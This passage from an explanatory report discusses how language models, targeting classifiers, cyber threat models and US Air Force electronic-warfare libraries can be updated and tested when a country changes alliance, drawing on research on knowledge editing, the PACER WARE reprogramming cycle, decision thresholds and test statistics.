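Edits also damage facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured five editing methods on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. On average, the edits changed about 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed, but they also disturbed about 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. At those rates, an edit that removed a country from an alliance could easily corrupt what the model had learned about that country's radars.

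Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Each layer of a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, and this internal signal varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For any direction *k*, they compare the change caused by an edit with the signal's usual size:

R_k = size of the change along *k* ÷ usual size of the signal along *k*

If the usual size is 10, a change of 0.02 gives an R_k of 0.002, which is negligible. If the usual size is 0.01, the same change gives an R_k of 2, so the edit is twice as large as the normal signal. In the layers the researchers listed for Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction was more than four million times as strong as the weakest. So even a small edit can be large relative to the weakest signals, and the effects can build up over a series of edits. For several editing methods, higher R_k values went with worse scores,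 but a high R_k does not prove that answers will get worse, and the researchers present their theory as a hypothesis.

Newer methods do better. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that information edited into a late layer can arrive too late for the model's next step. They made the same edit in more than one place, which raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points. That nearly doubled the score, but only to about 32 per cent, and made the edits less precise.

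*EngramEdit* (2026) changes a separate memory that particular word sequences activate. On multi-step questions, it was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest rival method. Anyone considering it for military use would need to know its absolute accuracy, since three times a very low score can still be low.

### Retraining

Retraining a model from scratch lets developers add new text, remove bad examples and correct labels throughout the data. For a large language model, this is the most thorough remedy but also the slowest and most expensive. A small image classifier is much cheaper to retrain, and if it reports only an object's type, a change of alliance may not require retraining.

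New training data does not remove the old facts, because a library of world news still contains decades of articles written before the treaty, which are accurate as history. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, three of the models had the most conflicts between old and new office-holders for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a later cutoff, still had many for changes between 2022 and 2024. This suggests that a later cutoff may partly move the problem to more recent events. Dates on training documents might help a model distinguish old facts from new ones.

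For most alliance changes, the evidence favours supplying current documents first and removing the old ones, with fine-tuning on the consequences of the change if the model has to work offline. Direct editing is a poor choice when a wrong consequence could get people killed. These experiments used open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The strongest current systems may well handle conflicting documents better, as Qwen3 did compared with Qwen2.5, but a force would have to test whether they do on its own questions.

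### Tests on foreign-policy and military decisions

Old assumptions about alliances matter more as language models enter military planning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon and that xAI had agreed to let its model Grok be used in classified systems.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested whether country names affect a model's advice. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers then swapped the countries in these scenarios to make 66,473 questions for seven models. Some combinations deliberately contradicted current politics.

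All seven models had some country-specific biases. They often recommended less escalation and intervention when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The questions had no correct answers, so the results measure tendencies rather than errors, and developers have since replaced these models. But the same design would work well for testing models when an alliance changes. Staff could keep a scenario the same, replace a long-standing ally with the new one, and see whether the advice differs for any reason other than the facts supplied.

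A single run would not be enough to show whether a model still assumes old alliances. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models changed their decisions when a crisis prompt was reworded or run again. It also cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. If a Western country left its alliance, a model could still favour it even after learning the new membership list.

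*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment. Many answers showed strong strategic reasoning, but the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous political situations with many actors. A change of alliance is usually a situation of this political kind.

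### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

Image models can fail in a similar way when conditions change, and their confidence scores may not reveal the failure. The best-known case dates from 2021, according to Air Force Times. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition model. Developers first gave it data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

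The model was right about 25 per cent of the time, but Major General Daniel Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". A crew that trusted its confidence score would have expected ten mistakes in 100 identifications and got about 75. Raising the confidence threshold for alerts might not have helped, since the model gave its wrong answers high scores too. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which mattered most.

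A change of alliance can create the same conditions. A force may have thousands of satellite images of a former ally's missile launchers but few taken from the ground or by a low-flying drone, because it never expected to fight that ally. Developers can generate artificial images to fill the gap, but they still need real ones to test the model.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a retest of that model. A more recent exercise, DASH-2, tested AI on planning rather than recognition. ThreatBeat reports that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If such a tool still assumed that a former ally's airbase was available, all ten plans might depend on it, and having ten options would falsely reassure commanders.

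### Threat models in cyber defence

A threat model in cyber defence is a set of assumptions about who is likely to attack a network, by what routes and with what tools. A political change affects each of these assumptions differently. The threat model may be a written document, a set of detection rules, or a trained model that ranks alerts.

| Assumption | If an enemy becomes an ally | If an ally becomes an enemy |
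|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Lower the country's priority only if its intrusions stop | Study its hacking units, which analysts may have ignored |
| By what routes | Keep watching the old routes, because other attackers can use them | Review shared networks, accounts and software suppliers |
| With what tools | Keep the detection signatures, because others may reuse the tools | Assume it knows the defences that allies shared with it |

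Even an accurate list of enemies can leave out the route an attack takes. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from a trusted American software company. A defence that blocked only Russian network addresses would not have stopped it.

### The 2025 reports about Russia

In early 2025, while the Trump administration was seeking talks with Russia over the war in Ukraine, news reports raised the question of whether policy had changed US cyber threat models. Zero Day's *Did Trump Admin Order U.S. Cyber Command and CISA to Stand Down* compares these reports. The Guardian reported that a memo at CISA, which helps protect US civilian networks, listed China but not Russia among its priorities. A source told the newspaper that managers had verbally ordered analysts not to follow or report on Russian threats.

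CISA denied this, saying its mission included defending against Russia and that there had been "no change in our posture". CyberScoop's *DHS says CISA won’t stop looking at Russian cyber threats* reported a similar denial from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Denies Reports of Shift in Cybersecurity Posture Amid Russian Threats*, a department spokesperson said the memo was "not from the Trump Administration", which leaves open whether one existed. The claim about CISA remains unproven. Zero Day could not confirm the memo or the verbal order, and one of its sources had heard from one CISA colleague that the memo existed and from another that it did not.

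The Record separately reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations abroad, to stop planning against Russia. The Washington Post then reported that planning would continue, but that Cyber Command had to pause active offensive operations during negotiations. Former officials said such pauses were common. One of them, Jason Kikta, said that stopping planning would be far more unusual, because options become outdated when the other side patches software or rearranges its networks. He thought a halt of a few days would do no harm but that a few weeks would be risky.

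A government can reasonably pause its own attacks to help negotiations, or move scarce analysts to a greater danger, but neither decision is evidence about what Russian hackers are doing. If network logs still show their intrusions, the threat model should still include them, whatever the state of diplomacy. Policymakers can decide which alerts analysts handle first, but the detection rules should change only when technical evidence supports it.

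Losing staff can lower a threat's priority even if no one orders the change. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, although its acting director had recently told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. With fewer analysts, some alerts will wait longer or never be investigated, even if every country stays on the threat list.

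A decision to stop investigating one state's intrusions can distort a trained model. Suppose a network suffers 100 serious intrusions a year, 20 of them by that state. If analysts stop investigating the state, the next year's training data contains no labelled examples of its attacks, even if it carries out 20 more. A model trained on that data may rank similar alerts lower, and the shortage of confirmed cases will seem to justify the decision.

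Analysts can guard against this by investigating a random sample of alerts regardless of priority. If they sample 10 per cent, the chance of missing all 20 intrusions is about 12 per cent (0.9^20), assuming each produces one alert. If they sample 20 per cent, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

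## Ordering a change and operating until it is loaded

Engineers can retrain a model and analysts can rewrite a threat assessment, but only someone with the right authority can order a country's designation changed to ally. Even an urgent order takes time to reach every radar and jammer, and until it does, crews have to work with equipment that they know has the wrong designation.

### Who may change a designation

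The table shows a typical division of authority, again using the battery on the northern border.

| Level | What it decides | When the northern neighbour joins the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Which countries and groups are allies or enemies, and who may declare a force hostile | Signs the treaty and withdraws the declaration that the neighbour's forces are hostile |
| Theatre commander | Rules of engagement, airspace and identification criteria for a region, within the government's limits | Cancels permission to fire on the neighbour's aircraft and opens corridors for them |
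| Unit | The identity of a particular track, and when to load an approved file | Labels one approaching fighter "friend" and loads the new library overnight |

Junior officers should have more freedom to stop an attack than to permit one. A lieutenant who doubts a "hostile" label should be able to hold fire at once, because waiting for a minister could kill a friendly crew. Adding a force to the hostile list should need senior approval, since it lets every unit attack people who have done nothing. But holding fire can let an attacker through, so the lieutenant should report the doubt immediately. The lieutenant should leave the label unchanged until a senior officer decides, because changing it to "friend" could switch off warnings that the lieutenant's own crew still needs.

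### When orders conflict or the authority has fallen

Suppose the defence ministry announces that the neighbour will be an ally from midnight, but an order that regional headquarters issued the same afternoon still lists the neighbour's aircraft as hostile. From midnight, the crew should hold fire on those aircraft unless one attacks, keep tracking them and ask headquarters which instruction to follow.

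An order that changes a friend to a foe deserves more suspicion than the reverse, because an enemy who could forge one might start a war between allies. If the crew receives a message that a long-standing ally became hostile an hour ago, they should confirm it through a second channel before attacking anyone based on status alone.

Multinational forces need to agree in advance whose reprogramming procedures to follow. The Department of the Air Force requires its units under joint or multinational control to follow the controlling force's procedures when these conflict with its own. This rule settles how units load a file, but if two governments disagree about who the enemy is, each contingent still needs its own government's permission to fire.

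After a coup, two people may claim to be defence minister, or nobody in authority may be reachable. Forces already plan for an officer's absence. In a March 2026 supplement for the 51st Fighter Wing at Osan, South Korea, the Department of the Air Force directs the command post to call the next person on a checklist if the wing's electronic warfare officer is unavailable. A force could keep a similar list of people authorised to change designations, with a way for crews to verify each person's identity.

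If nobody on the list is left, or two people on it give opposite orders, the safest course is to accept no new hostile designations and stop attacking anyone solely because of their status. The crew can still defend themselves and the people they protect against an actual attack. They should also secure their IFF keys and stop treating a friendly IFF reply as sufficient proof that someone is on their side, because part of their own army may have joined the coup. Radio contact and an escort, which Uzbek forces reportedly used with Afghan aircraft in 2021, still work when nobody knows who governs an aircraft's home country.

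Permissions to attack could also expire on a set date unless somebody in authority renews them. A unit cut off during a real invasion might be unable to get a renewal, so the expiry should never remove its right to fight off an attack.

### The US Air Force's reprogramming cycle

The most developed public procedure for changing fielded equipment covers US jammers and radar warning receivers. It goes back at least to the U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994). The current version, DAFMAN 10-703, has four stages under the code name PACER WARE.

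The first stage is change detection. Analysts and computer programs compare intercepted signals with the known limits for each radar and flag any signals that fall outside them. Aircrews can also report a problem through an operational change request. Intelligence staff then validate the change by judging whether it is a real capability of the enemy system, but programmers start work without waiting for their answer.

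A change of allegiance could easily go unnoticed at this stage, because the radar's signal stays the same and the flagging programs would detect nothing unusual. The Department of the Air Force lists five possible grounds for a change request: a new threat, a known threat with altered signals, a crew's idea for an improvement, a change in the operating environment, and a new use for the equipment. A treaty or coup fits best under the operating environment, but somebody who follows politics has to send the request.

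In the second stage, impact determination, engineers work out how the change affects each piece of equipment. The reprogramming centre and the responsible command then choose one of five responses. The table shows how each response would apply to a new alliance.

| Response | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Take no action | A flare dispenser reacts to any approaching missile, whoever fired it |
| Change tactics | Crews avoid the ally's air-defence zone until both sides have exchanged codes |
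| Reprogram mission data or the main software | The library shows the ally's radars as friendly |
| Change existing hardware | Technicians fit a receiver that covers the ally's frequencies |
| Acquire new hardware | The ally's aircraft need compatible IFF transponders |

The centre sends units a system impact message, which describes the problem and recommends what to do in the meantime. A unit may first learn of the change from this message.

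In the third stage, reprogramming, the centre writes and tests the new file. It then sends a reprogramming impact message, which explains the effects of loading the file and of not loading it. It usually also sends a maintenance instruction message with the installation steps.

In change delivery, the last step, the centre distributes the file and the command sends an implementation message, which the manual defines as "authorization, not direction, to load software". The unit's commander makes the final decision. At Osan, maintenance staff may not start until the operations group commander, the deputy or the mission director approves, even though higher headquarters has already authorised the change.

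Leaving the loading of an update to local commanders makes sense when the update improves a jammer, because they know which aircraft are about to fly. It is a weakness when allegiance changes, since two wings following the rules could patrol the same border with opposite labels for the same ally. Headquarters should order everyone to load the file by a deadline and let commanders choose when to do it within that time. Any aircraft that must fly before loading the file should operate under extra restrictions.

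Foreign buyers of American equipment may have to wait longer because their updates go through the same process plus reviews of what the United States may disclose to them. An ally could therefore still be using the old designation after American units have dropped it.

### How fast a change should arrive

Every PACER WARE message carries one of three priorities. Routine changes normally wait for the next scheduled update, and the wing at Osan allows itself 120 days to load one after the reprogramming impact message appears. Urgent changes, which are typical of a crisis, should reach flying units within 72 hours of validation, although the command and the reprogramming centre can negotiate a different deadline. For emergency changes during combat, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the file within 24 hours of validation, and flying units then act on it immediately.

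These targets exclude the time before validation. Suppose an ally defects on Monday, staff request a change on Wednesday, and analysts validate it on Friday. A file that meets the 72-hour goal could still arrive as late as the following Monday.

A library that marks an ally's fighter as hostile seems to qualify for an emergency change request, because the manual's grounds for one include equipment characteristics that might cause death, serious injury or extensive damage.

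### RAND's estimate of the real speed

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the process for the Air Force in 2021. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* that reprogramming must take seconds to minutes to keep up with the most adaptable enemy radars. They asked the people who did each step how long it took. The best case was an emergency change to mission data for a single radar or jammer, and the worst was a low-priority change with several delays.

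| Stage | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process it | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| Analyse it | Real time to 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Share and store the result | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Gather and study the intelligence | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write new mission data | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
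| Write new main software (F-16) | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Test the update (F-16) | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Adding up a column would be misleading, because an urgent change can skip the early stages, and testing mission data takes far less time than testing the main software. Even so, experts told the researchers that a non-routine change to mission data for one known threat took weeks or months at best. That is far longer than the manual's 24-hour goal, although the two periods are measured from different starting points.

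Automating one step would mostly move the queue to the next. Vedula and colleagues reported that basic automation within the existing process might make it up to ten times faster, reducing one part from months to days. Some of the work is physical. For example, maintenance crews have to spend hours removing equipment that could start a fire before they load new software.

The target of seconds to minutes applies to radars that alter their signals during a fight. For simple threats that change slowly, the researchers thought a year or more could be soon enough. Changing an ally's designation, by contrast, needs no new recordings or computer model of a radar. If the library keeps allegiance in its own table, staff can change one line and test the result. Getting the decision and loading the file will probably take longer.

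A squadron can defect in an hour, however, and no file will arrive in time. People can pass on a warning much faster. The researchers estimated that sharing intelligence and coordinating a response takes a few dozen minutes. This is too slow to stop a missile already in flight, but a warning can reach crews before their next patrol.

### Progress since the RAND study

The Air Force has shown that individual updates can reach aircraft quickly. In a 2021 test described in Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test*, an F-16's electronic warfare system received new mission data in the air for the first time. In another test, described in Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes*, an E-3G radar aircraft sent data to specialists on the ground, who corrected the file and returned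 it within an hour.

Reaching that speed routinely is harder. Losey (2024) reported in *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* that the commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does much of the reprogramming, thought a three-hour update was within reach. He had once called it a "moonshot". A few months later the wing's commander told DefenseScoop (2024) that he would not set a numerical goal, because people who met it might think they had done enough. His worry is reasonable, but without a number outsiders can't easily tell whether the wing is getting faster.

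In 2025 the wing gained a squadron to reprogram command, surveillance and rescue aircraft, as well as missiles that home in on radars (DefenseScoop, 2025). That September its new commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, told Breaking Defense (2025) that its support for operations in the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific and Europe was "nonstop". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Fenner described a process that still depended on people. Aircraft landed and sent their sensor data to the United States, where engineers decided whether anything had changed enough to justify a new file. One squadron had helped to cut a production timeline by half. According to Air Combat Command, the wing also used the exercise Bamboo Eagle 25-1 to test a system for analysing flight data from several types of aircraft in one place.

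A newer software design could remove one of the delays that RAND identified. A briefing by the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describes an architecture, with a January 2026 release, that isolates flight and safety software from mission systems. Engineers could then update the mission software without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness. Aircraft will benefit only once they adopt the design, and older ones may never do so.

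### Equipment that adapts itself in flight

The RAND researchers' long-term answer is equipment that reprograms itself. They distinguish adaptive equipment, which follows rules that people wrote before the flight, from cognitive equipment, which uses machine learning to work out new rules in flight. An adaptive receiver might recognise a known radar whose signal has drifted outside its usual limits. A cognitive one could detect a signal that is in no library, infer from the radar's behaviour that it is dangerous, and try a way of jamming it.

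The case for this is strong when the enemy's radars also run on software. Some can change their signal with every pulse, so a library of past signals may not contain a match. An aircraft may also have lost contact with the specialists on the ground. Vedula and colleagues compare a cognitive system to an experienced intelligence analyst who rides in the aircraft but works at a computer's speed.

Even an analyst aboard an aircraft could not decide that an ally had become an enemy, and the machine has weaker grounds for doing so. The researchers' example is a radar that suddenly switches on, changes its signal and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft. This may well be a threat, but a nervous new ally's air-defence crew might do the same when an unfamiliar aircraft approaches. The behaviour justifies a warning and perhaps a change of course, but it is very weak evidence of whose side the crew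 is on.

Equipment that learned allegiances on its own could also be deceived. An enemy could fly aircraft harmlessly past a patrol every day for a month, until the patrol's equipment learned to treat them as friendly. Even without deception, 20 aircraft that learned from 20 different flights could return with 20 different lists of friends, and headquarters would have no single version to check or correct.

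Waiting for approval could be dangerous if an ally defects while an aircraft is in its airspace, but the equipment can help without changing the designation. It could show "listed as friendly, but tracking us with a fire-control radar" and recommend that the pilot leave. It could also adjust its jamming against a radar that is guiding a missile at the aircraft, since that is a response to conduct. Jamming should still have limits, because it can blind a friendly radar. A person should approve any new rule about allegiance before it takes effect, and anything else the equipment learned should go to the reprogramming centre after landing.

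Cognitive equipment was still immature when RAND studied it. The researchers found too little labelled data from real operations and cited specialists who warned that methods for validating software had not caught up with systems that learn. They thought the Air Force could have adaptive and cognitive capabilities by 2035 if it invested immediately and continuously. Work was continuing in 2026, when AirPro News' *USAF Awards AI Electronic Warfare Contract to Pacific Defense* reported that Pacific Defense and Perceptronics had received a 12-month contract for AI-enabled airborne electronic warfare systems.

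### Working safely with an outdated file

While crews wait for a new file, the Air Force's electronic warfare staff tell them what their equipment can no longer do. The staff may also suggest new tactics, areas to avoid or different targets. A change of allegiance needs further measures, because equipment that works perfectly may still treat a friend as an enemy.

Commanders can restrict fire through the weapons-control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Moving from free to tight protects a new ally whose aircraft are missing from the library and appear as unknown, but not one whose aircraft the library still marks as hostile, because crews would use the outdated entry to identify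 them. Commanders therefore need to order "hold" for those aircraft, or forbid crews from treating the library's label as identification.

Switching off automatic fire gives a person the chance to notice the mistake, but it slows the defence against real missiles. A battery could keep the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, whose steep, fast paths no aircraft can follow, and require an operator's order for everything else. It would have to require that order even for missiles that fly like aircraft, because the Patriot battery in 2003 mistook a Tornado jet for one.

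Restricted zones keep the two sides apart until their systems agree, much as France held back its Mirage F1s in 1991. Planners can work out the size of a zone from the time a crew needs for its checks. If calling the ally's liaison officer and getting an answer takes three minutes, an aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers 40 km in that time. The crew must therefore start the call while the aircraft is at least 40 km outside the range at which they would have to fire.

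An extra human identification check works best when it brings new evidence. Both F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 looked at the Black Hawks, and the second pilot didn't correct the first one's misidentification. A radio call to the aircraft, a flight plan from the ally or a slower pass by an escort would add more than a second person looking at the same screen.

When an ally becomes an enemy, an outdated "friend" label endangers crews. They should stop relying on it as sole proof that an aircraft is friendly, move vulnerable aircraft out of reach, and watch all the former ally's aircraft for hostile conduct. For a change of designation in either direction, the restrictions should last until every unit in the area has proved that it is running the new file, not just until headquarters sends it.

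### Deciding whether to fire when the designation is in doubt

Sometimes a crew must decide before anybody can settle who is on which side. A probability alone will not tell them what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose a commander judges that hitting a friend is nine times as bad as missing a foe, and let *p* be the chance that an aircraft is hostile. The expected cost of firing is 9 × (1 − *p*), and the expected cost of holding fire is *p*. Firing is better only if *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 90 per cent. More generally:

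threshold = cost of hitting a friend ÷ (cost of hitting a friend + cost of missing a foe)

Now suppose the crew hears an unconfirmed report that the main user of one type of fighter has changed sides. If the report is false, 2 per cent of those fighters are hostile, and if it is true, 60 per cent are. The crew thinks both equally likely, so the hostile share to use is halfway between them, at 31 per cent. One of the fighters then fails to answer an IFF query. With the reply rates used earlier for friendly and hostile aircraft:

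chance hostile = (0.31 × 0.99) ÷ (0.31 × 0.99 + 0.69 × 0.05) = 89.9 per cent

This is just under the threshold, so the crew should hold fire.

| What the crew believes | Chance that the silent aircraft is hostile | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent are hostile | 29% | 6.41 | 0.29 | Hold |
| Even odds between 2 and 60 per cent | 89.9% | 0.91 | 0.90 | Hold, narrowly |
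| 60 per cent are hostile | 97% | 0.29 | 0.97 | Fire, if the rules of engagement allow it |

The silence is also evidence that the defection really happened, so averaging the 29 and 97 per cent in the table, to get 63 per cent, would be a mistake.

In the middle row, the two choices are so close that a small change in the crew's guess would reverse the result. If they thought the report 55 per cent likely to be true, the chance would rise to 91 per cent and firing would be the better choice by this calculation. If another fighter of the same type had answered correctly a few minutes earlier, the chance would fall to about 82 per cent. The crew therefore gains far more from another piece of evidence than from a more careful calculation. While holding fire, they can call the aircraft by radio, ask the former ally's liaison officer, ready their decoys and turn their weapons towards it, much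 as the crew of USS Coontz did in 1987. If the aircraft attacks, they can respond to its conduct.

The nine-to-one ratio is invented, and a commander defending an aircraft carrier with thousands of people aboard might choose a lower one. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the same silent fighter would be a target. The commander should set the ratio in a dated order before a crew needs it. Otherwise the crew will use the default a programmer chose, perhaps years earlier and for a different war.

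## Testing an update before it is used

The new file that will let the northern battery lift its restrictions may contain mistakes. Before anyone loads it, testers need to show that it changes the neighbour's designation and everything that depends on that designation, including alarms, map colours and permission to fire, and that it changes nothing else. This last check is easy to neglect because the people who wrote the update naturally look at the entry they meant to change. Testers do this check with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to show that what worked before still works.

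It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, so that a typing error doesn't waste a day of flying.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second person | The change matches the signed order | Faults in the software that uses the file |
| Automated consistency checks | Entries and rules do not contradict one another | Wrong facts that agree with one another |
| Replay of recorded encounters | Which past answers the update would alter | Situations that nobody has recorded |
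| Laboratory test with real hardware | The equipment accepts the file and reacts in time | Signals that the laboratory cannot produce |
| Live trial | The crew and equipment work together around real aircraft | Rare errors, because there are few flights |

### Checking the file against the order

The reviewer should compare the changed line with the signed order, because a programmer's summary may repeat the programmer's misunderstanding. Suppose a treaty covers a neighbour's armed forces, but one airbase has rebelled and rejected it. A programmer who marks the whole country as friendly has included the rebels. If the testers work from the same summary, they will expect the wrong results, and the file will pass every later test. The reviewer should also check the start time and time zone, and write down the expected results before seeing what the new file produces.

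Software can then search for contradictions, such as a force listed as friendly in the allegiance table but still on the declared-hostile list. It can also find entries without a date or owner.

Some rules have few enough combinations of conditions that every one can be checked. The battery's firing rule, which also covers attacking aircraft that are not on the hostile list, has 48. The hostile list determines the identity condition for a given country's aircraft, which leaves 24. Before the treaty, the rule permits fire on the neighbour's aircraft in five of these, always with an officer's approval. In four of the five, the aircraft is attacking. In the fifth, it is inside the zone while the order is in force, and is neither attacking nor leaving.

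After the treaty, the battery should be allowed to fire on the neighbour's aircraft only in the four cases of attack. A computer can run all 24 combinations for each of the neighbour, the eastern enemy and civil airliners, and exactly one of the 72 answers should change. If none changes, the update has not reached the rule. If five change, somebody has also removed the battery's permission to defend itself against an attack by the neighbour's aircraft.

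### Replaying recorded encounters

Engineers can run recordings of past encounters through the old and new versions and compare the answers. They have to compare them case by case, because the total number of changes can be right even when some of the changes are wrong. Suppose the update should relabel the aircraft in 4,000 recorded encounters. The new version could change exactly 4,000 answers by relabelling 3,900 of the right aircraft and 100 airliners.

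If a system uses fixed rules, testers can compare its answers before and after the update exactly, and need to read only those that differ. A retrained model's confidence may shift slightly on every recording, so testers have to decide beforehand how large a shift matters. For a language model, they need to run each case several times. They also need to include many questions whose answers should stay the same, because direct edits often disturb related facts.

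Replay cannot show how aircraft would respond to the new version, however many recordings testers use, because the aircraft in them were reacting to the old system. A jet that turned away after a warning will turn away again in the replay, even if the new version would have given no warning. The archive also shows the neighbour's pilots behaving as adversaries, never using a shared corridor or answering the alliance's IFF queries. Testers have to simulate flights in which they do, and the first simulations will rest partly on guesswork.

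### Laboratory and live tests

Laboratory tests can find faults that appear only when the file runs on the equipment, such as a library too large for a receiver's memory. The Department of the Air Force requires its reprogramming centres to test each change in the laboratory but lets them choose the method. They can feed simulated signals to real equipment (hardware-in-the-loop testing), run a computer simulation, or use "critical analysis". A centre can therefore comply without using the real receiver.

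The centre also checks that the file works with the equipment ground crews use to load and test it. If that equipment reports a false fault, the centre may tell crews to ignore the message while engineers correct the equipment's software. This instruction should have an end date, since crews who get used to ignoring a warning may also ignore a real one.

Flight tests follow only "if required". The programme manager for each type of aircraft evaluates the software and tells the command whether it needs flight or ground testing. For a change of allegiance, a useful live trial would have the new ally's aircraft fly past the battery with the battery's weapons disabled. That would test the file, the ally's transponders and the crew's understanding of the new display.

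The F-35 fighter shows how hard it is to make laboratory tests realistic. The aircraft combines signals from several sensors and compares them with its mission data files to tell the pilot what each object is. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds the American files and tests them before flight trials. In a series of annual reports, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that the laboratory lacked the equipment to test files fully under realistic, demanding conditions. For example, it had too few signal generators, which imitate enemy radars. A file that lets the aircraft correctly identify a few radars at a time might still fail when dozens transmit at once.

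Even better laboratory testing would not have caught a problem that F-35 pilots met near Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew there, later said that intelligence had located an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system, but that his jet did not identify it as one. He thought the SA-20 might have been using a wartime mode that nobody had seen before. Testers cannot replay a signal that nobody has recorded, but they can check that the equipment reports an unfamiliar signal as unknown. Even a correct identification would not have shown whose side the system was on, because Greece, a NATO member, also owns SA-20s.

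### How many trials are enough

As with the drone's image classifier after the fall of Kabul, a system that passes 300 trials without an error could still be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for any number of trials. Suppose a system makes mistakes at a rate *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers commonly look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

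(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3 ÷ n

The true error rate is probably lower than *p*, but the test can't support a stronger claim. Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and more trials if any errors occur.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 | About 630 |
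| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

The error rate a force can tolerate depends on how often it will use the system. If 50 batteries each assess ten aircraft a day, an error rate of 1 per cent means five mistakes a day, and a rate of one in 1,000 means one every two days. Even elaborate trials usually include too few cases to confirm error rates this low. In 2023 F-35 testers completed 64 missions in a high-fidelity simulator as part of the aircraft's operational evaluation. If they had checked those missions for misidentifications and found none, the true rate could still have been almost 5 per cent of missions.

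The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which similar scenes are not. Suppose testers have 3,000 images of the neighbour's fighter, but they come from 30 flights with 100 images each. All the images from one flight share the same light, weather and camera angle. If the model recognises the fighter in the first image, it will probably recognise it in the other 99. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results within a flight are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same:

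effective trials = total images ÷ (1 + (images per flight − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to only about 59 independent trials (3,000 ÷ 50.5), and a perfect score would show only that the error rate is probably below 5 per cent. If ρ is 1, the images are equivalent to 30 trials and the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. A test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster, so it is safer to count flights instead of images.

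Testers also have to choose the right cases. If a set of 3,000 varied encounters includes only 30 with the new ally's aircraft, a perfect score is little evidence of how the system will treat the aircraft that the update was meant to protect. If the developers correct an error and the system then passes the same test, the second result is weaker evidence, because they may have fixed only the cases they had seen. They need fresh cases for the final test.

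At 20 flights a day, 3,000 live trials would take 150 days. Live flights are more useful for checking the simulator. If testers fly 30 varied approaches, reproduce them in the simulator and find that the system gives the same answers in both, they have better reason to trust the results from thousands of simulated approaches that were never flown.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

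The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for retesting both weapons that choose their own targets and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and identify any new operating states.

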